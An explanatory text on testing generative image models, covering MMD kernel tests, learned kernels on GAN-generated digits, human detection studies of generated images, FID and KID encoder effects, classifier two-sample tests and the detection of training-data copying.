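The median rule gave too large a bandwidth every time. Most pairs of points lie in different clusters, so the median distance is more than 20 units. But the distributions differ in the shape of the clusters, which are only a few units across. A kernel that wide treats any two points in the same cluster as nearly identical.

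Maximising the MMD alone chose a good bandwidth in some repetitions, but in many it chose one from a range where the test has little power. The estimate varies much more in that range, so it is sometimes large by chance. Dividing by the standard deviation corrects for this, and maximising the ratio never chose one of those bandwidths. The resulting test had close to the best power that any of the bandwidths could give.

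Blobs is an artificial problem that favours careful kernel choice, since the two distributions differ only at one small scale. But images of digits pose a similar problem. Most of their variation comes from which digit is shown and who wrote it, and a generator's faults may be small by comparison.

### The test on the digits

Sutherland and colleagues trained their own copy of the minibatch-discrimination GAN using code from Salimans and colleagues. They gave it 1,000 labelled digits and kept the best of several runs. The network they tested therefore had the same design as the one the annotators judged, but was trained separately.

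Several pixel-level artifacts made it trivial for a computer to tell the raw generated images from real ones, although the annotators had mostly missed any difference. To make the problem harder, Sutherland and colleagues set every generated pixel to pure black or pure white, which barely changed how the digits looked.

They then gave the kernel one adjustable weight for each of the 784 pixels. It multiplies each pixel by its weight before applying a Gaussian kernel, whose bandwidth is also adjustable. With black-and-white images, the squared distance between two digits is the sum of the squared weights of the pixels where they differ. A pixel with zero weight has no effect on the test. They searched for the weights using 2,000 samples in batches of 500.

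After choosing the weights, they ran the test on 100 new sets of samples, using 1,000 shuffles each time. For comparison, they also ran it with two ordinary Gaussian kernels that weight all pixels equally. One had a bandwidth chosen by the ratio, and the other used the median rule, which gave a bandwidth five times larger. The table gives the results. The power figure in its first row also appears in Gretton's (2018) lecture slides, *The Maximum Mean Discrepancy for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*.

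| Kernel | p-values over 100 repetitions | Power at the 0.01 level |
|---|---|---|
| One learned weight per pixel | 0.000 in 98 cases, 0.001 in 2 | 100% |
| Equal weights, bandwidth chosen by the ratio | as high as 0.135 | 57% |
| Equal weights, median-distance bandwidth | as high as 1.000 | 42% |

With the correction of Phipson and Smyth, each p-value of 0.000 would read about 0.001, which makes no difference to the conclusion here.

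This GAN would more likely than not have passed a single test at the 0.01 level with the median rule. Tuning the bandwidth increased the power somewhat, but the estimates for the median rule and the tuned bandwidth each come from 100 repetitions and have a standard error of about five percentage points, so the gap between them is uncertain. Learning the pixel weights increased the power far more. Two real digits can differ in many pixels because one is a 3 and the other an 8. A kernel that weights all pixels equally includes all of this ordinary variation, which hides a small fault confined to a few pixels.

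The median rule also gave a p-value of exactly 1.000 in three repetitions, meaning that no shuffle gave a smaller statistic than the true labelling. A perfect model would produce this result about once in 1,000 tests, so three in 100 is odd, and Sutherland and colleagues do not explain it.

### Too many slanted strokes, too few upright 1s

The learned weights help to locate the fault. The largest were on pixels around the outside of the image and along a vertical line down the centre. A high weight means that a pixel is useful for separating the two samples, but it does not show what is wrong with the pixel.

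Sutherland and colleagues used the witness function, as Lloyd and Ghahramani had, and examined digits at its extremes. The GAN produced slightly too many images that resemble a forward slash and too few upright 1s. This fits the weights, since an upright 1 has its ink along the central line.

The GAN produced about the right number of each digit, including 1s, but the wrong mix of slants. The researchers ran digit classifiers on the real and generated images and compared how often each digit appeared, using a chi-squared test, which measures whether two sets of counts differ by more than chance would explain. The p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as they should be when there is no difference, so checking only the digit counts would not have revealed the problem.

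Sutherland and colleagues say that people would find this fault hard to detect. Suppose a generator's only fault is that 2% of its output is slanted 1s that should be upright. An ideal annotator who knew about the fault, and saw equal numbers of real and generated digits one at a time, would answer correctly only 51% of the time, because the great majority of images contain no useful evidence. A grid of samples would not help much. Among 100 digits there are about ten 1s. If half of real 1s and 65% of generated 1s were slanted, the grid would contain 6.5 slanted 1s on average instead of 5, while chance alone would shift the count by about 1.6. A test that pools thousands of digits can detect an imbalance this small.

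### Which of these flaws matter

The test does not rank the faults by importance. Whether to act on them depends on what the digits are for, and Sutherland and colleagues leave that decision to the model's developer.

None of the faults matters much to someone who only wants legible digits to look at. The pixel-level artifacts in the raw images are invisible at a glance, and rounding to black and white mostly removes them. The artifacts could do real harm if someone trained another program on a mix of real and raw generated digits. If the share of generated images differed from one digit to another, the program might learn to recognise the artifacts instead of the shapes.

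The differences at the edges are harder to judge, because the weights do not show what the generator draws there. They might not matter to a person reading a single digit but might bother someone who joins digits into longer numbers, where the edges touch. A user who doesn't care about the edges can set the weights there to zero before the search, so that the test covers only the rest of the image.

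The wrong mix of slants matters most to people who use the generator to produce training data. A handwriting-recognition program trained on these digits would get too few upright 1s and might do worse on writers who write their 1s upright.

Salimans and colleagues trained a digit classifier from very few labelled examples, using generated images as extra training material. The GAN with feature matching made plainly fake digits but produced a better classifier than the GAN with minibatch discrimination, whose digits fooled the annotators. With 100 labelled digits, the feature-matching method misclassified an average of 93 test images out of 10,000. For that purpose, neither human inspection nor a two-sample test on the images would have been a safe way to choose between the models.

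### Training a generator on the test statistic

The MMD measures how far a generator is from its data, so a generator can be trained to reduce it. Dziugaite, Roy and Ghahramani (2015) did this in *Training generative neural networks via Maximum Mean Discrepancy optimization* by replacing the GAN's discriminator with the MMD. Li, Swersky and Zemel (2015) independently proposed the same idea in *Generative Moment Matching Networks*.

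Each training step estimates the squared MMD between a batch of generated digits and a batch of real ones, then adjusts the generator's weights to lower the estimate. Only two of the three averages in the MMD depend on the generator. Lowering the average similarity among generated digits pushes them apart, which works against collapse. Raising the average similarity between generated and real digits pulls the generated ones towards the data. There is no second network to train, so the generator doesn't have to be kept in balance with a discriminator.

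Dziugaite and colleagues also proved that, under certain conditions and with enough data, this procedure brings the true MMD close to the lowest value any generator of the same design could reach. This guarantee does not extend to how the digits look.

After a million training steps, which took about five hours, the generated digits still had many artifacts that do not occur in MNIST. But they scored well on the Parzen window estimate, the standard measure of the time, which Theis and colleagues later criticised. The held-out digits had an average log density of 315 under the new model, against 225 under the original GAN. The set-ups may differ in detail, but a score well above the 243 that Theis and colleagues found for real digits is a warning sign. On a collection of face photographs, the model also outscored the GAN, 2,283 to 2,057, though its faces were still clearly distinguishable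 from the real ones.

Dziugaite and colleagues suggested that the comparison favoured their model because, unlike the GAN, it had trained on something very close to the quantity they used to grade it. With a Gaussian kernel, the squared MMD is a squared difference between two Parzen window estimates.

The Inception score, introduced by Salimans and colleagues, shares this problem with the MMD. It uses a pretrained image classifier to grade a batch of generated images. A batch scores well if the classifier assigns each image confidently to one category and the batch as a whole covers many categories. Salimans and colleagues warned that training a model directly on the score would produce adversarial examples, images that exploit the classifier's weaknesses. They recommended the score only as a rough guide for models trained on an independent criterion.

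Training a generator to lower a statistic does little to correct faults that barely affect that statistic, so a low value at the end mostly confirms that the training worked. The degree-two polynomial kernel described earlier is an extreme case. A generator that matches the mean and variance of the data has an MMD of zero under this kernel, so a test with it will never detect wrong tails, however many samples it uses. The Gaussian kernel can detect any difference given enough samples, but some differences affect its MMD so little that training and testing with it will both miss them at realistic sample sizes. A test with a different kernel, on data not used to train the generator, has a better chance of finding them.

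Choosing the kernel for power after training has finished provides such a check, because the kernel is chosen to detect whatever differences remain. The size of the MMD is not enough on its own. For the digits from the minibatch-discrimination GAN, the MMD under the learned pixel weights was quite small, yet the test separated the two samples every time because the estimate hardly varied. Sutherland and colleagues therefore also trained a generator to minimise the ratio of the MMD to its standard deviation, with the kernel fixed. They tried updating the kernel during training as well, so that it would keep detecting new differences, but had difficulty getting the optimisation to work.

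They also connected the MMD to feature matching. Matching the average of the discriminator's features is the same as minimising an MMD with a linear kernel, which compares only means. A generator that repeated one well-chosen image could in principle match that average. With Gaussian kernels on the same features, no single image can match the whole distribution, so the generator has to produce varied images.

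In his 2018 slides, Gretton summed up the early attempts to train on a fixed kernel with the remark "Need better image features." Later GANs trained a second network alongside the generator to find the features that best separated real images from generated ones. Their samples were better, but each generator had been trained against its own kernel, so a test of the finished model still needs a kernel that wasn't used in training.

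## What people see and miss in generated images

Asking people to sort real images from generated ones is a kind of two-sample test, with people as the classifier. The annotators who scored 52.4% on GAN digits took part in a small one. In *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (2023), Stein, Cresswell and colleagues ran a much larger one to find out whether the automatic scores researchers use to rank image generators agree with human judgement.

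### A thousand people and 41 generators

Each of the 41 generators was trained on one of four image collections: 13 on CIFAR-10, 11 on ImageNet (photographs in 1,000 categories), 9 on FFHQ (portraits from the photo site Flickr) and 8 on LSUN-Bedroom (photographs of bedrooms). The generators included GANs and diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it step by step until an image remains.

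The researchers paid 1,036 people, at least 25 for each generator, and collected more than 207,000 responses. Each participant evaluated one generator, labelling 40 practice images and then 200 test images as real or fake, one at a time, knowing that half were real. The program showed the correct answer after every response, so people could learn what to look for. The human error rate was the share of the 200 test images that a participant labelled wrongly, and a rate of 50% would mean that people were guessing.

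No generator reached a human error rate of 50%, the rate expected from guessing. Two diffusion models came closest, with 43.7% and 43.6% on CIFAR-10, whose images are only 32 pixels wide and leave little room for visible mistakes. Their standard errors were about one percentage point, so guessing can't explain even these results. On the larger images, the best generators had error rates of 38.7% for bedrooms, 33.0% for ImageNet and 29.9% for faces. The least convincing generators had error rates of 8.8%.

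Participants took only one to two seconds per image on average, so these figures reflect quick judgments. A convincing generator also made people doubt real photographs. In the bedroom experiments, participants called 13% of the real photographs fake when tested with one of the weakest generators and 33% when tested with the best, although the real photographs came from the same pool.

### Seventeen scores that disagreed with people

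Stein and colleagues computed 17 automatic metrics for the same generators. Some measure overall quality, including the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), for which lower is better. Others are meant to measure a single property, such as variety or copying from the training data. None correlated strongly with the human error rate. The bedroom generators are one example of a score differing widely from human judgement.

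| Bedroom generator | Type | FID | Human error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion-Projected GAN | GAN | 1.79 | 14.8% |
| ADM with dropout | Diffusion | 2.20 | 38.7% |
| Projected GAN | GAN | 2.23 | 14.2% |
| StyleGAN | GAN | 2.65 | 21.7% |
| Unleashing Transformers | Transformer | 3.58 | 20.9% |
| Improved DDPM | Diffusion | 4.54 | 29.7% |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 5.18 | 26.7% |
| Consistency model | Consistency | 8.27 | 15.5% |

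The Diffusion-Projected GAN has the best FID of the eight models, yet people found its images among the easiest to recognize as generated. DDPM has almost three times the FID and a human error rate almost twice as high. Diffusion models did best in human evaluations on every dataset except faces, where they were level with GANs, but GANs often had better FIDs.

Stein and colleagues traced much of the disagreement to the feature encoder, the pretrained network that turns each image into the numbers a metric compares. FID uses Inception-V3, which was trained to sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 categories. The researchers made heatmaps of the image regions that most affected the score. These regions were mostly outside the face in portraits and tended to cover a single object in bedrooms.

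They then replaced Inception with eight other encoders and recommended DINOv2, which was trained on 142 million images without category labels. The Fréchet distance computed on DINOv2 features agreed much better with the human error rates, and the heatmaps covered the structure of the whole image. The choice of distance formula mattered far less than the choice of encoder. For any given encoder, the Fréchet distance and the kernel distance, an MMD estimate with a polynomial kernel of degree three, ranked the generators almost identically.

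The evidence against Inception is stronger than the evidence for DINOv2 in particular. Two other encoders, CLIP and MAE, also agreed with people far better than Inception did. The researchers chose DINOv2 after comparing nine encoders against one set of human answers, so some of its advantage may be luck. Each collection also had only 8 to 13 generators, and with eight, a correlation must reach about 0.71 to be significant at the 0.05 level.

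### Human accuracy on newer generators

Studies since 2025 disagree widely about how well people can spot images generated from written descriptions. In *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025), more than 12,500 players of an online quiz gave about 287,000 answers and were right 62% of the time. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 participants were right 54% of the time on average. In *People spot AI-generated images from recent models 54% of the time*, Das reports for the research group Epoch AI that US adults recognise images from early versions of Midjourney, a popular image generator, about 71% of the time, compared with 54% for models released since 2025.

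Results for portraits conflict even more. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits*, showed 1,664 adults 20 portraits each, some real and some made by ChatGPT-4o or Imagen 3 in July 2025. Participants scored 85.2% on average, and scores fell with age. In a test of 125 people described in ANU's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), those with ordinary face-recognition ability did only slightly better than chance.

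The choice of images probably accounts for much of the gap. Pavão deliberately used difficult images, and the test with 125 participants excluded faces with obvious flaws. Kamali, Nakamura and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such selection in *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images*. They made more than 3,000 images with three systems available in 2024 and kept 450 of the most convincing. Participants recognised 76% of these as generated, excluding images that more than 90% of people got right. The researchers then made 482 new images from 39 of the same written descriptions and discarded none. The hand-picked images were harder to recognise than 84% of the new ones. Results from selected images therefore depend on the selection as well as the generator.

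People also identify generated images more accurately with more viewing time or practice. Their accuracy on generated images rose from 72% after one second to 82% after 20 seconds, so participants in the 2023 experiments would probably have identified more of them if they had looked longer. In *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation* (2025), seeing a few examples raised people's accuracy on generated images from 42% to 56%. In *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026), US government analysts also improved after a 30-minute lesson.

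Software can now beat people at the same task. In *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave 198 of the portraits to 19 models that can answer questions about images. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.8%, compared with 88.5% for adults in their twenties. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 recognised every generated portrait but labelled 23% of the real photographs as generated. Like the human participants, the models saw one portrait at a time.

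### A generator that never draws a 4

Judging images one at a time limits what even a perfect judge can find. Suppose the ten digits are equally common in the real data, and a generator never draws a 4 but is otherwise perfect, so each of the other nine digits makes up a ninth of its output. If a judge sees one image that is equally likely to be real or generated, the best strategy is to call every 4 real and every other digit generated, which is right only 55% of the time.

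Suppose a generator never produces the digit 4 but produces the other nine digits realistically and equally often. A person judging one image at a time can be sure that any 4 is real. Any other digit is slightly more likely to be generated, because it makes up 1/9 of the generator's output and only 1/10 of the real data. The best strategy is to answer "real" for every 4 and "generated" for everything else. This is right for all the generated images and 10% of the real ones, so with equal numbers of each, the judge scores (100% + 10%)/2, or 55%.

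Only a judge who knows about the fault can score that much. Anyone else sees well-formed digits and has no basis for telling real from generated. Practice with feedback would hardly help, because 40 practice images, half of them real, would include about two 4s, and few people would notice that both were real.

The absence of 4s is obvious in the whole set. If 4s make up 10% of real images, the probability that 100 real images contain no 4 is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 0.00003. The probability that they lack at least one of the ten digits is at most 0.0003. A two-sample test isn't given the 10% figure, but it can use the reference sample instead. If 100 real images include ten 4s and 100 generated images include none, randomly shuffling the "real" and "generated" labels puts all ten 4s in the "real" group only about 0.08% of the time.

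The test needs a suitable statistic, such as a count of each digit or a kernel that separates one digit from another. A kernel that mainly compared stroke thickness would miss a difference in how often each digit appears. Human votes can also serve as a test of the whole set if there are enough of them and the judges know what to look for. With 1,000 votes, a score of 55% is about three standard errors above the 50% expected from guessing.

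Stein and colleagues had a real case of missing variety among their 41 generators. They ran one diffusion model, DiT, at two settings of its guidance, which controls how strongly the model steers each image towards the requested category. Stronger guidance raised the human error rate from 28.6% to 33.0%, a difference of about two standard errors. It also made the images within each category much more alike. The FID rose from 2.80 to 17.24, and the distance on DINOv2 features also got worse. Participants could not penalise the repetition, because they couldn't tell from one convincing image of a dog that the next hundred would look much the same.

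Generated faces may have a similar fault. The study behind the ANU announcement, *Too good to be true*, found that its generated faces were more average than real ones, that is, unusually symmetrical and well proportioned. Each face is plausible on its own, but a set of them has too little variety. This may not hold for every generator. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, which used faces from a diffusion model and a racially diverse set of people, found that viewers rated generated faces as more distinctive than real ones.

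Sometimes people can't tell which generator made an image even when the image contains enough evidence to identify it. Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Visual Idiosyncrasies in Text-to-Image Models*, gave the same written descriptions to four current generators. Sixty-nine participants each studied nine images from each of two generators, then sorted ten new images by source. They were right 62.6% of the time. An ordinary image classifier, trained on far more images, averaged 99.99% on the same pairs of generators.

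Most of the clues were consistent tendencies rather than mistakes. Texture statistics alone were enough to identify which of four generators had made an image 99.8% of the time. One generator drew larger objects on average, and the generators also favoured different styles and backgrounds that the descriptions did not specify. A one-sentence hint about these tendencies raised human accuracy to 71.6%. The experiment compared generators only with each other, but such tendencies could also help distinguish generated images from real photographs.

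### Convincing samples from a poor model

Convincing images are weak evidence that a generator models its data well. Theis and colleagues showed that a model can produce good samples while assigning low likelihood to the data, or produce poor samples while assigning it high likelihood.

The lookup table of training images described earlier produces convincing samples but has a poor likelihood. The mixture of 99% white noise and 1% excellent model has a good likelihood, even though almost all of its samples are noise.

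Theis and colleagues then combined the two ideas by replacing the white noise with near-copies of training images. The new mixture produces convincing images at least 99% of the time, and its log-likelihood is still at most 4.6 nats below that of the excellent model. Anyone could therefore make the output of almost any model look realistic by mixing in near-copies, with almost no reduction in likelihood.

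A model can be useful even if a viewer would reject it after looking at its samples. Suppose a mixture that draws from white noise 99% of the time and from an excellent model 1% of the time has to fill in the missing part of a photograph. Bayes' theorem reweights the two components by how probable each makes the visible part. If the excellent model's log-likelihood for that part is 1,000 nats higher than the noise's, the 99-to-1 preference for noise has practically no effect, and the mixture fills in the photograph as well as the excellent model would.

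Researchers often check whether a model has copied its training images by printing generated images beside the most similar training images. Theis and colleagues found that this check fails easily. In one of their examples, moving a small photograph by two pixels, a change that is hard to see, made a different training image the closest match. They also argued that people can't tell by looking whether a model produces only a small fraction of all plausible images, because a person can look at only a tiny number of them.

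### Slack guitar strings and resizing filters

People are better than many tests at detecting faults in the meaning of an image. Kamali and colleagues catalogued such faults in generated photographs, including a guitar with slack strings, shadows that fall in different directions, a shirt with unreadable lettering, and scenes that make no social sense, such as people in bathing suits at a funeral. A person can spot such a fault in a single image. A kernel that compares pixels measures the slack strings only as slight differences in a few pixels, and an encoder will register them only if its training made it sensitive to such details.

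Kamali and colleagues collected 34,675 comments in which participants explained what gave an image away. Most comments were about bodies and faces. Only 21% mentioned objects that could not work, although such objects appeared in 59% of the difficult images that the researchers examined.

Tests, by contrast, can reject a generator for differences that no viewer would care about. Peng and colleagues shrank their images to two pixels by two, and a classifier trained on these still identified which of four generators had made an image 85% of the time. Scores based on encoders can be just as sensitive to trivial details. When Stein and colleagues resized the real portraits for comparison, the choice between two standard filters changed one GAN's FID by 1.0, which is more than the difference between the best and third-best of their nine face generators (2.11 and 2.89).

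## Bedrooms and faces: pixels against learned features

Tests that reject a generator over details no viewer would care about are of little use for choosing between generators. Lopez-Paz and Oquab ran into this problem when they trained GANs on photographs of bedrooms and faces and used a classifier to separate the generated images from real photographs. Given raw pixels, the classifier could tell every GAN's images from real ones, whether the GAN was good or bad. They could rank the GANs usefully only after passing the images through a network trained on other photographs.

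### The classifier two-sample test

The test replaces human judges with a program trained for the task. If the real and generated examples come from the same distribution, no classifier can do better than guess on examples it has not seen. The test has five steps:

1. Take equal numbers of real and generated examples, label them 0 and 1, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it at random into a training part and a held-out part.
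3. Train a classifier on the training part to estimate the probability that an example is generated.
4. Compute its accuracy on the held-out part, counting any estimate above one half as the answer "generated". This accuracy is the test statistic.
5. Find the p-value, and reject the null hypothesis if it is at or below the significance level.

The last step needs no label shuffling. If the null hypothesis is true, each answer on a held-out example is right with probability 1/2, so the number of right answers among n examples follows a binomial distribution. For large n, the accuracy is roughly normal with mean 1/2 and variance 1/(4n).

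Suppose a classifier gets 52.4% of held-out examples right, the same score as the annotators who judged the GAN digits. With 1,000 held-out examples, the standard deviation under the null hypothesis is 1.58 percentage points, so the accuracy is 1.52 standard deviations above 50% and the p-value is about 0.065. With 10,000, the standard deviation falls to 0.5 points, so the same accuracy is 4.8 standard deviations above 50% and the p-value is below 0.000001.

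Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derive the power. If the classifier's true accuracy is 1/2 + ε, the power is approximately

Φ((ε√n − z/2) / √(1/4 − ε²))

where Φ is the normal probability used earlier and z is 1.645 for a test at the 0.05 level. For a true accuracy of 52.4%, the power is 45% with 1,000 held-out examples and 99.9% with 10,000. Reaching 80% takes about 2,700.

The formula involves a trade-off, because every example used to train the classifier is one fewer for the test. Flexible classifiers can learn complicated patterns that simple ones miss, but they need more training data. With 4,000 labelled images, a simple classifier might reach 53% accuracy after training on 1,000, which leaves 3,000 for the test and gives a power of 95%. A flexible classifier might need 3,000 training images to reach 55%, which leaves 1,000 and gives a power of 94%. The experimenter can compare any number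 of classifiers, provided that the comparisons use only the training images.

A poor classifier makes the generator look better than it is, though it does not cause false alarms. Bischoff and colleagues fitted a single normal distribution to data from a mixture of several, where the best possible classifier would be right 65% of the time. With too few samples or too small a network, their trained classifier scored about 50%, as if the model were perfect. They warn that a researcher can get a flattering score by putting little work into the classifier.

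Lopez-Paz and Oquab had good results with a network that had only one hidden layer of 20 units. They used it to compare conference papers on Bayesian inference with papers on deep learning, with about 200 held-out papers. At the 0.01 level, their test rejected in all 500 trials, while the standard MMD test rejected in 91%. When both samples came from the Bayesian papers, their test rejected 0.2% of the time.

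### Every GAN fails on pixels

Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained DCGAN, a GAN whose two networks use convolutional layers, which apply the same small filter at every position in an image. They used bedroom photographs from the LSUN collection and face photographs from Labeled Faces in the Wild. They trained for 1, 10, 50, 100 or 200 epochs (passes through the data) and used four widths each for the generator and discriminator, which makes 80 possible combinations per collection. They then tested the GANs on 10,000 held-out examples with an MMD test, the small neural network and a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an image according to the most similar training images.

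Lopez-Paz and Oquab trained a new classifier on fresh data to distinguish real images from generated ones. A GAN's discriminator already does this, but they did not reuse it because it may have overfit to particular artifacts of the generator it trained against.

On raw pixels, all the tests separated real from generated images almost perfectly, however good the GAN's images looked, because the generated images contained a faint checkerboard pattern. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, traced the pattern to deconvolution, the operation that many generators use to enlarge a grid of numbers. Each number in the small grid contributes to a patch of the larger one, and neighbouring patches can overlap unevenly. If the patches are three pixels wide and start two pixels apart, every second pixel falls in two patches and the others in only one. In two dimensions,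 this uneven overlap forms a checkerboard. The network could in principle learn to compensate, but a large fraction of the generators of the time produced the pattern, which was most visible in strong colours. Odena and colleagues removed it by first resizing the grid and then applying an ordinary convolution.

The rejections were correct, since the generated images did differ from photographs. But the test was useless for choosing a model, because a GAN trained for one epoch scored nearly the same as one trained for 200. Sutherland and colleagues had a similar problem with digits and reduced it by rounding every pixel to black or white, but that would ruin a colour photograph.

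The problem seen with checkerboards also occurs with handwritten digits. Bischoff and colleagues modelled the 1s in MNIST with a single normal distribution and then with a mixture of 20. The mixture's digits look better, but a classifier separated both sets from real 1s with 100% accuracy. Small errors in each pixel add up, so a classifier can easily tell generated images with many pixels from real ones.

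### Testing features instead

Lopez-Paz and Oquab then used ResNet-34, a network trained to classify the photographs in ImageNet, to convert every real and generated image into features, and ran the same three tests on these features. They reasoned that a network trained on natural photographs responds to what those photographs contain, such as edges and textures, so a classifier using its features would distinguish images by how natural they look.

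The scores now varied between GANs, so the tests could rank them. For each collection, Lopez-Paz and Oquab printed samples from three GANs that scored well and three that scored badly, and described the first group's samples as good and the second's as poor. They admit that these rankings are hard to evaluate objectively, and they did not check them against human ratings. They recommend using the rankings to decide when to stop training and which model to keep.

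The classifier's probabilities also show which generated images were easiest to recognize as fake. The images that the classifier confidently labeled fake looked worse than those it labeled real with low confidence. When the classifier still separates a GAN's images from real ones perfectly, the paper suggests using a weaker classifier, or measuring the area under the classifier's training curve instead of its final accuracy.

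### What the encoder decides

Adding an encoder changes the null hypothesis. If the real and generated images have the same distribution, their features do too, so a rejection on features still shows that the images differ. But the features can match even when the images differ, because an encoder can turn different images into identical features. If an encoder discarded colour, a generator whose only fault was a green tint would pass at the same rate as a perfect generator, however large the sample. A pass therefore supports only the claim that the features match.

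Even a simple transformation of the pixels can reverse the result. *PT-MMD* (Potapov, Colbert and colleagues, 2019) tested two GANs trained on LSUN photographs, comparing 1,000 generated images with 1,000 real ones. One was PGAN, which starts from a tiny image and repeatedly enlarges and refines it. PGAN passed with a Gaussian kernel on the distance between pixels, with an average p-value of 0.23. It failed, with an average p-value of 0.003, when the test replaced the pixels with a Haar transform, which records how brightness changes horizontally, vertically and diagonally, and left out the part that records average brightness. The other GAN, an earlier design whose images had blurrier edges, failed both times.

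Potapov and colleagues used 250 shuffles and did not count the actual labelling. Phipson and Smyth's correction raises the average p-value from 0.003 to about 0.007, which does not change the result.

The choice of encoder is therefore part of the claim being tested. Whether an encoder can safely discard the checkerboard depends on what the images are for, as with the artifacts in the GAN digits.

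### FID and Kernel Inception Distance

Most researchers who compare images through an encoder report a distance instead of a test. The usual one is the Fréchet Inception Distance, whose encoder, Inception-v3, produces 2,048 features per image. It summarises each set of images by the mean μ and covariance matrix Σ of its features, where the covariance matrix records how much each feature varies and how the features vary together. With r for real and g for generated,

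FID = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

where Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the real values have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the generated values have mean 0.3 and standard deviation 1.2, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04, or 0.13. Two sets of features with the same means and covariances get a distance of zero, however different their distributions are otherwise.

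The FID computed from samples is too high on average. Two finite samples from the same distribution have slightly different means, and because FID squares the difference, chance differences always add to the distance. Even a perfect generator therefore scores above zero. More images reduce this bias, but Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, found it still present with 10,000 images. Because the bias also varies between generators, Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, conclude that comparing two generators at the same sample size is unreliable.

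Bińkowski and colleagues proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) as an alternative. It is the unbiased estimate of the squared MMD on Inception features, with the kernel k(x, y) = (x·y/2048 + 1)³, where x and y are feature vectors. A perfect generator scores zero on average. Because the kernel is a polynomial of degree three, KID compares means, covariances and third moments, which capture skewness. It cannot detect differences that appear only in higher moments, such as heavier tails on both sides.

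Researchers usually report either distance without a p-value. A reader who sees FIDs of 2.3 and 2.4 then can't tell whether the gap is larger than chance would produce, or whether either model differs detectably from the real data. Researchers could compute a p-value with a permutation test, which works with any statistic. FID's bias wouldn't be a problem, because it would inflate the shuffled values as much as the observed one. The distances alone don't provide an error rate, but they can rank models whose p-values would all be tiny.

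As a baseline, ImageNet's real validation photographs, which the generators do not train on, have an FID of 1.68 against its training photographs. Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, fine-tuned generators to lower the Fréchet distance directly and reached an FID of 0.72, well below the real photographs' score. People still preferred the real photographs to images from the best generator in the study.

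Yang and colleagues also measured how much the result depends on the encoder. They fine-tuned copies of one generator, each on a different encoder's features, and scored every copy under several encoders. The table gives each copy's distance to the training photographs divided by the validation photographs' distance to them, so real photographs score 1.

| Encoder used in fine-tuning | Score on Inception | Score on DINOv2 | Score on MAE |
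|---|---|---|---|
| None (original generator) | 1.98 | 10.13 | 13.81 |
| Inception | 0.48 | 7.52 | 8.51 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 10.88 |
| MAE | 3.83 | 5.30 | 1.11 |

Each copy scores best on the encoder it trained with. Measured with Inception, the copy trained on Inception is half as far from the training photographs as real photographs are, but with the other two encoders it is 7.5 and 8.5 times as far away. The copies trained on DINOv2 and MAE scored worse on Inception than the original generator, although Yang and colleagues found that the copies' pictures had better object structure.

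FID, which compares images using an encoder's features, can even improve (fall) when the images get visibly worse. Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AdvFD*, froze a generator and searched for a single noise pattern that would lower the FID when added to every image. The pattern leaves obvious speckle, yet it lowered the FID from 3.31 to 2.56.

### Protein images that ImageNet does not cover

A network trained on ImageNet's everyday photographs may encode other kinds of image poorly. Osokin, Chessel and colleagues faced this problem with microscope images of yeast cells in *GANs for Biological Image Synthesis* (2017). Each image has a red channel, which shows a protein found where the cell is growing, and a green channel, which shows one of several other proteins. They trained GANs on 26,909 images covering six of the proteins shown in green.

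Even very small networks could separate the generated cells from real ones almost perfectly, as with the bedrooms. Osokin and colleagues judged ImageNet features clearly unsuitable for cells, so they instead weakened the classifier by penalising steep changes in its output between similar images. Its score then approximates the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other if both were piles of earth. They trained the classifier on one part of the held-out images and computed the score on the rest. Training sometimes failed and gave wild values, so they reported the median over ten random splits.

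They did not calculate p-values, but they compared real images with other real images to provide reference values for the score. Two sets showing the same protein scored between −0.6 and 0.8. The penalty can push the score below zero when the sets are very similar. Sets showing different proteins scored between 2.8 and 23.9, and the lowest of these scores came from two proteins known to occupy similar places in the cell.

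GANs trained on one protein at a time averaged 0.8, compared with −0.1 for real images. Osokin and colleagues also wanted a GAN that could show all six proteins in the same cell, which microscopes could not do. Their best design averaged 1.4. Two simpler designs averaged 3.7 and 3.8, so their output differed from the real images about as much as one protein differs from its closest neighbour, a comparison that a biologist can interpret more easily than a p-value.

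Osokin and colleagues trained their best GANs on the same objective as the classifier that scored them, which might have biased the comparison. They therefore repeated it with two other kinds of classifier, one of them an ordinary real-or-fake classifier, and these GANs scored above the standard GAN with both. Visual inspection also supported the ranking, but it was easy to miss that the standard GAN produced almost the same green channel every time for a given red channel. This became visible when the researchers printed, side by side, several green channels generated for the same red channel.

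### When a generator copies its training data

A generator that copies real images has perfectly realistic output. It passes the usual test against its own training images, as Stone's toy model did. It can also pass against held-out images because, as in the construction by Gretton and colleagues, random picks from a stored set of real images look like fresh real images as long as no image is picked twice.

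Repeated images reveal copying if the sample is large enough. If a generator stores 50,000 training images and returns one at random each time, any two of its images are the same with probability 1/50,000. A sample of 100 images contains 4,950 pairs, so it will probably contain no repeats. A sample of 1,000 contains about 10 repeated pairs, and a sample of 10,000 about 1,000, while a held-out set of photographs contains practically none. Lopez-Paz and Oquab credit a discussion with Gretton for this point. The test statistic must also be sensitive to repeats. A count of identical images would find them, but they raise the average similarity within the generated sample by at most 0.00002, so a test with a broad kernel can easily miss them.

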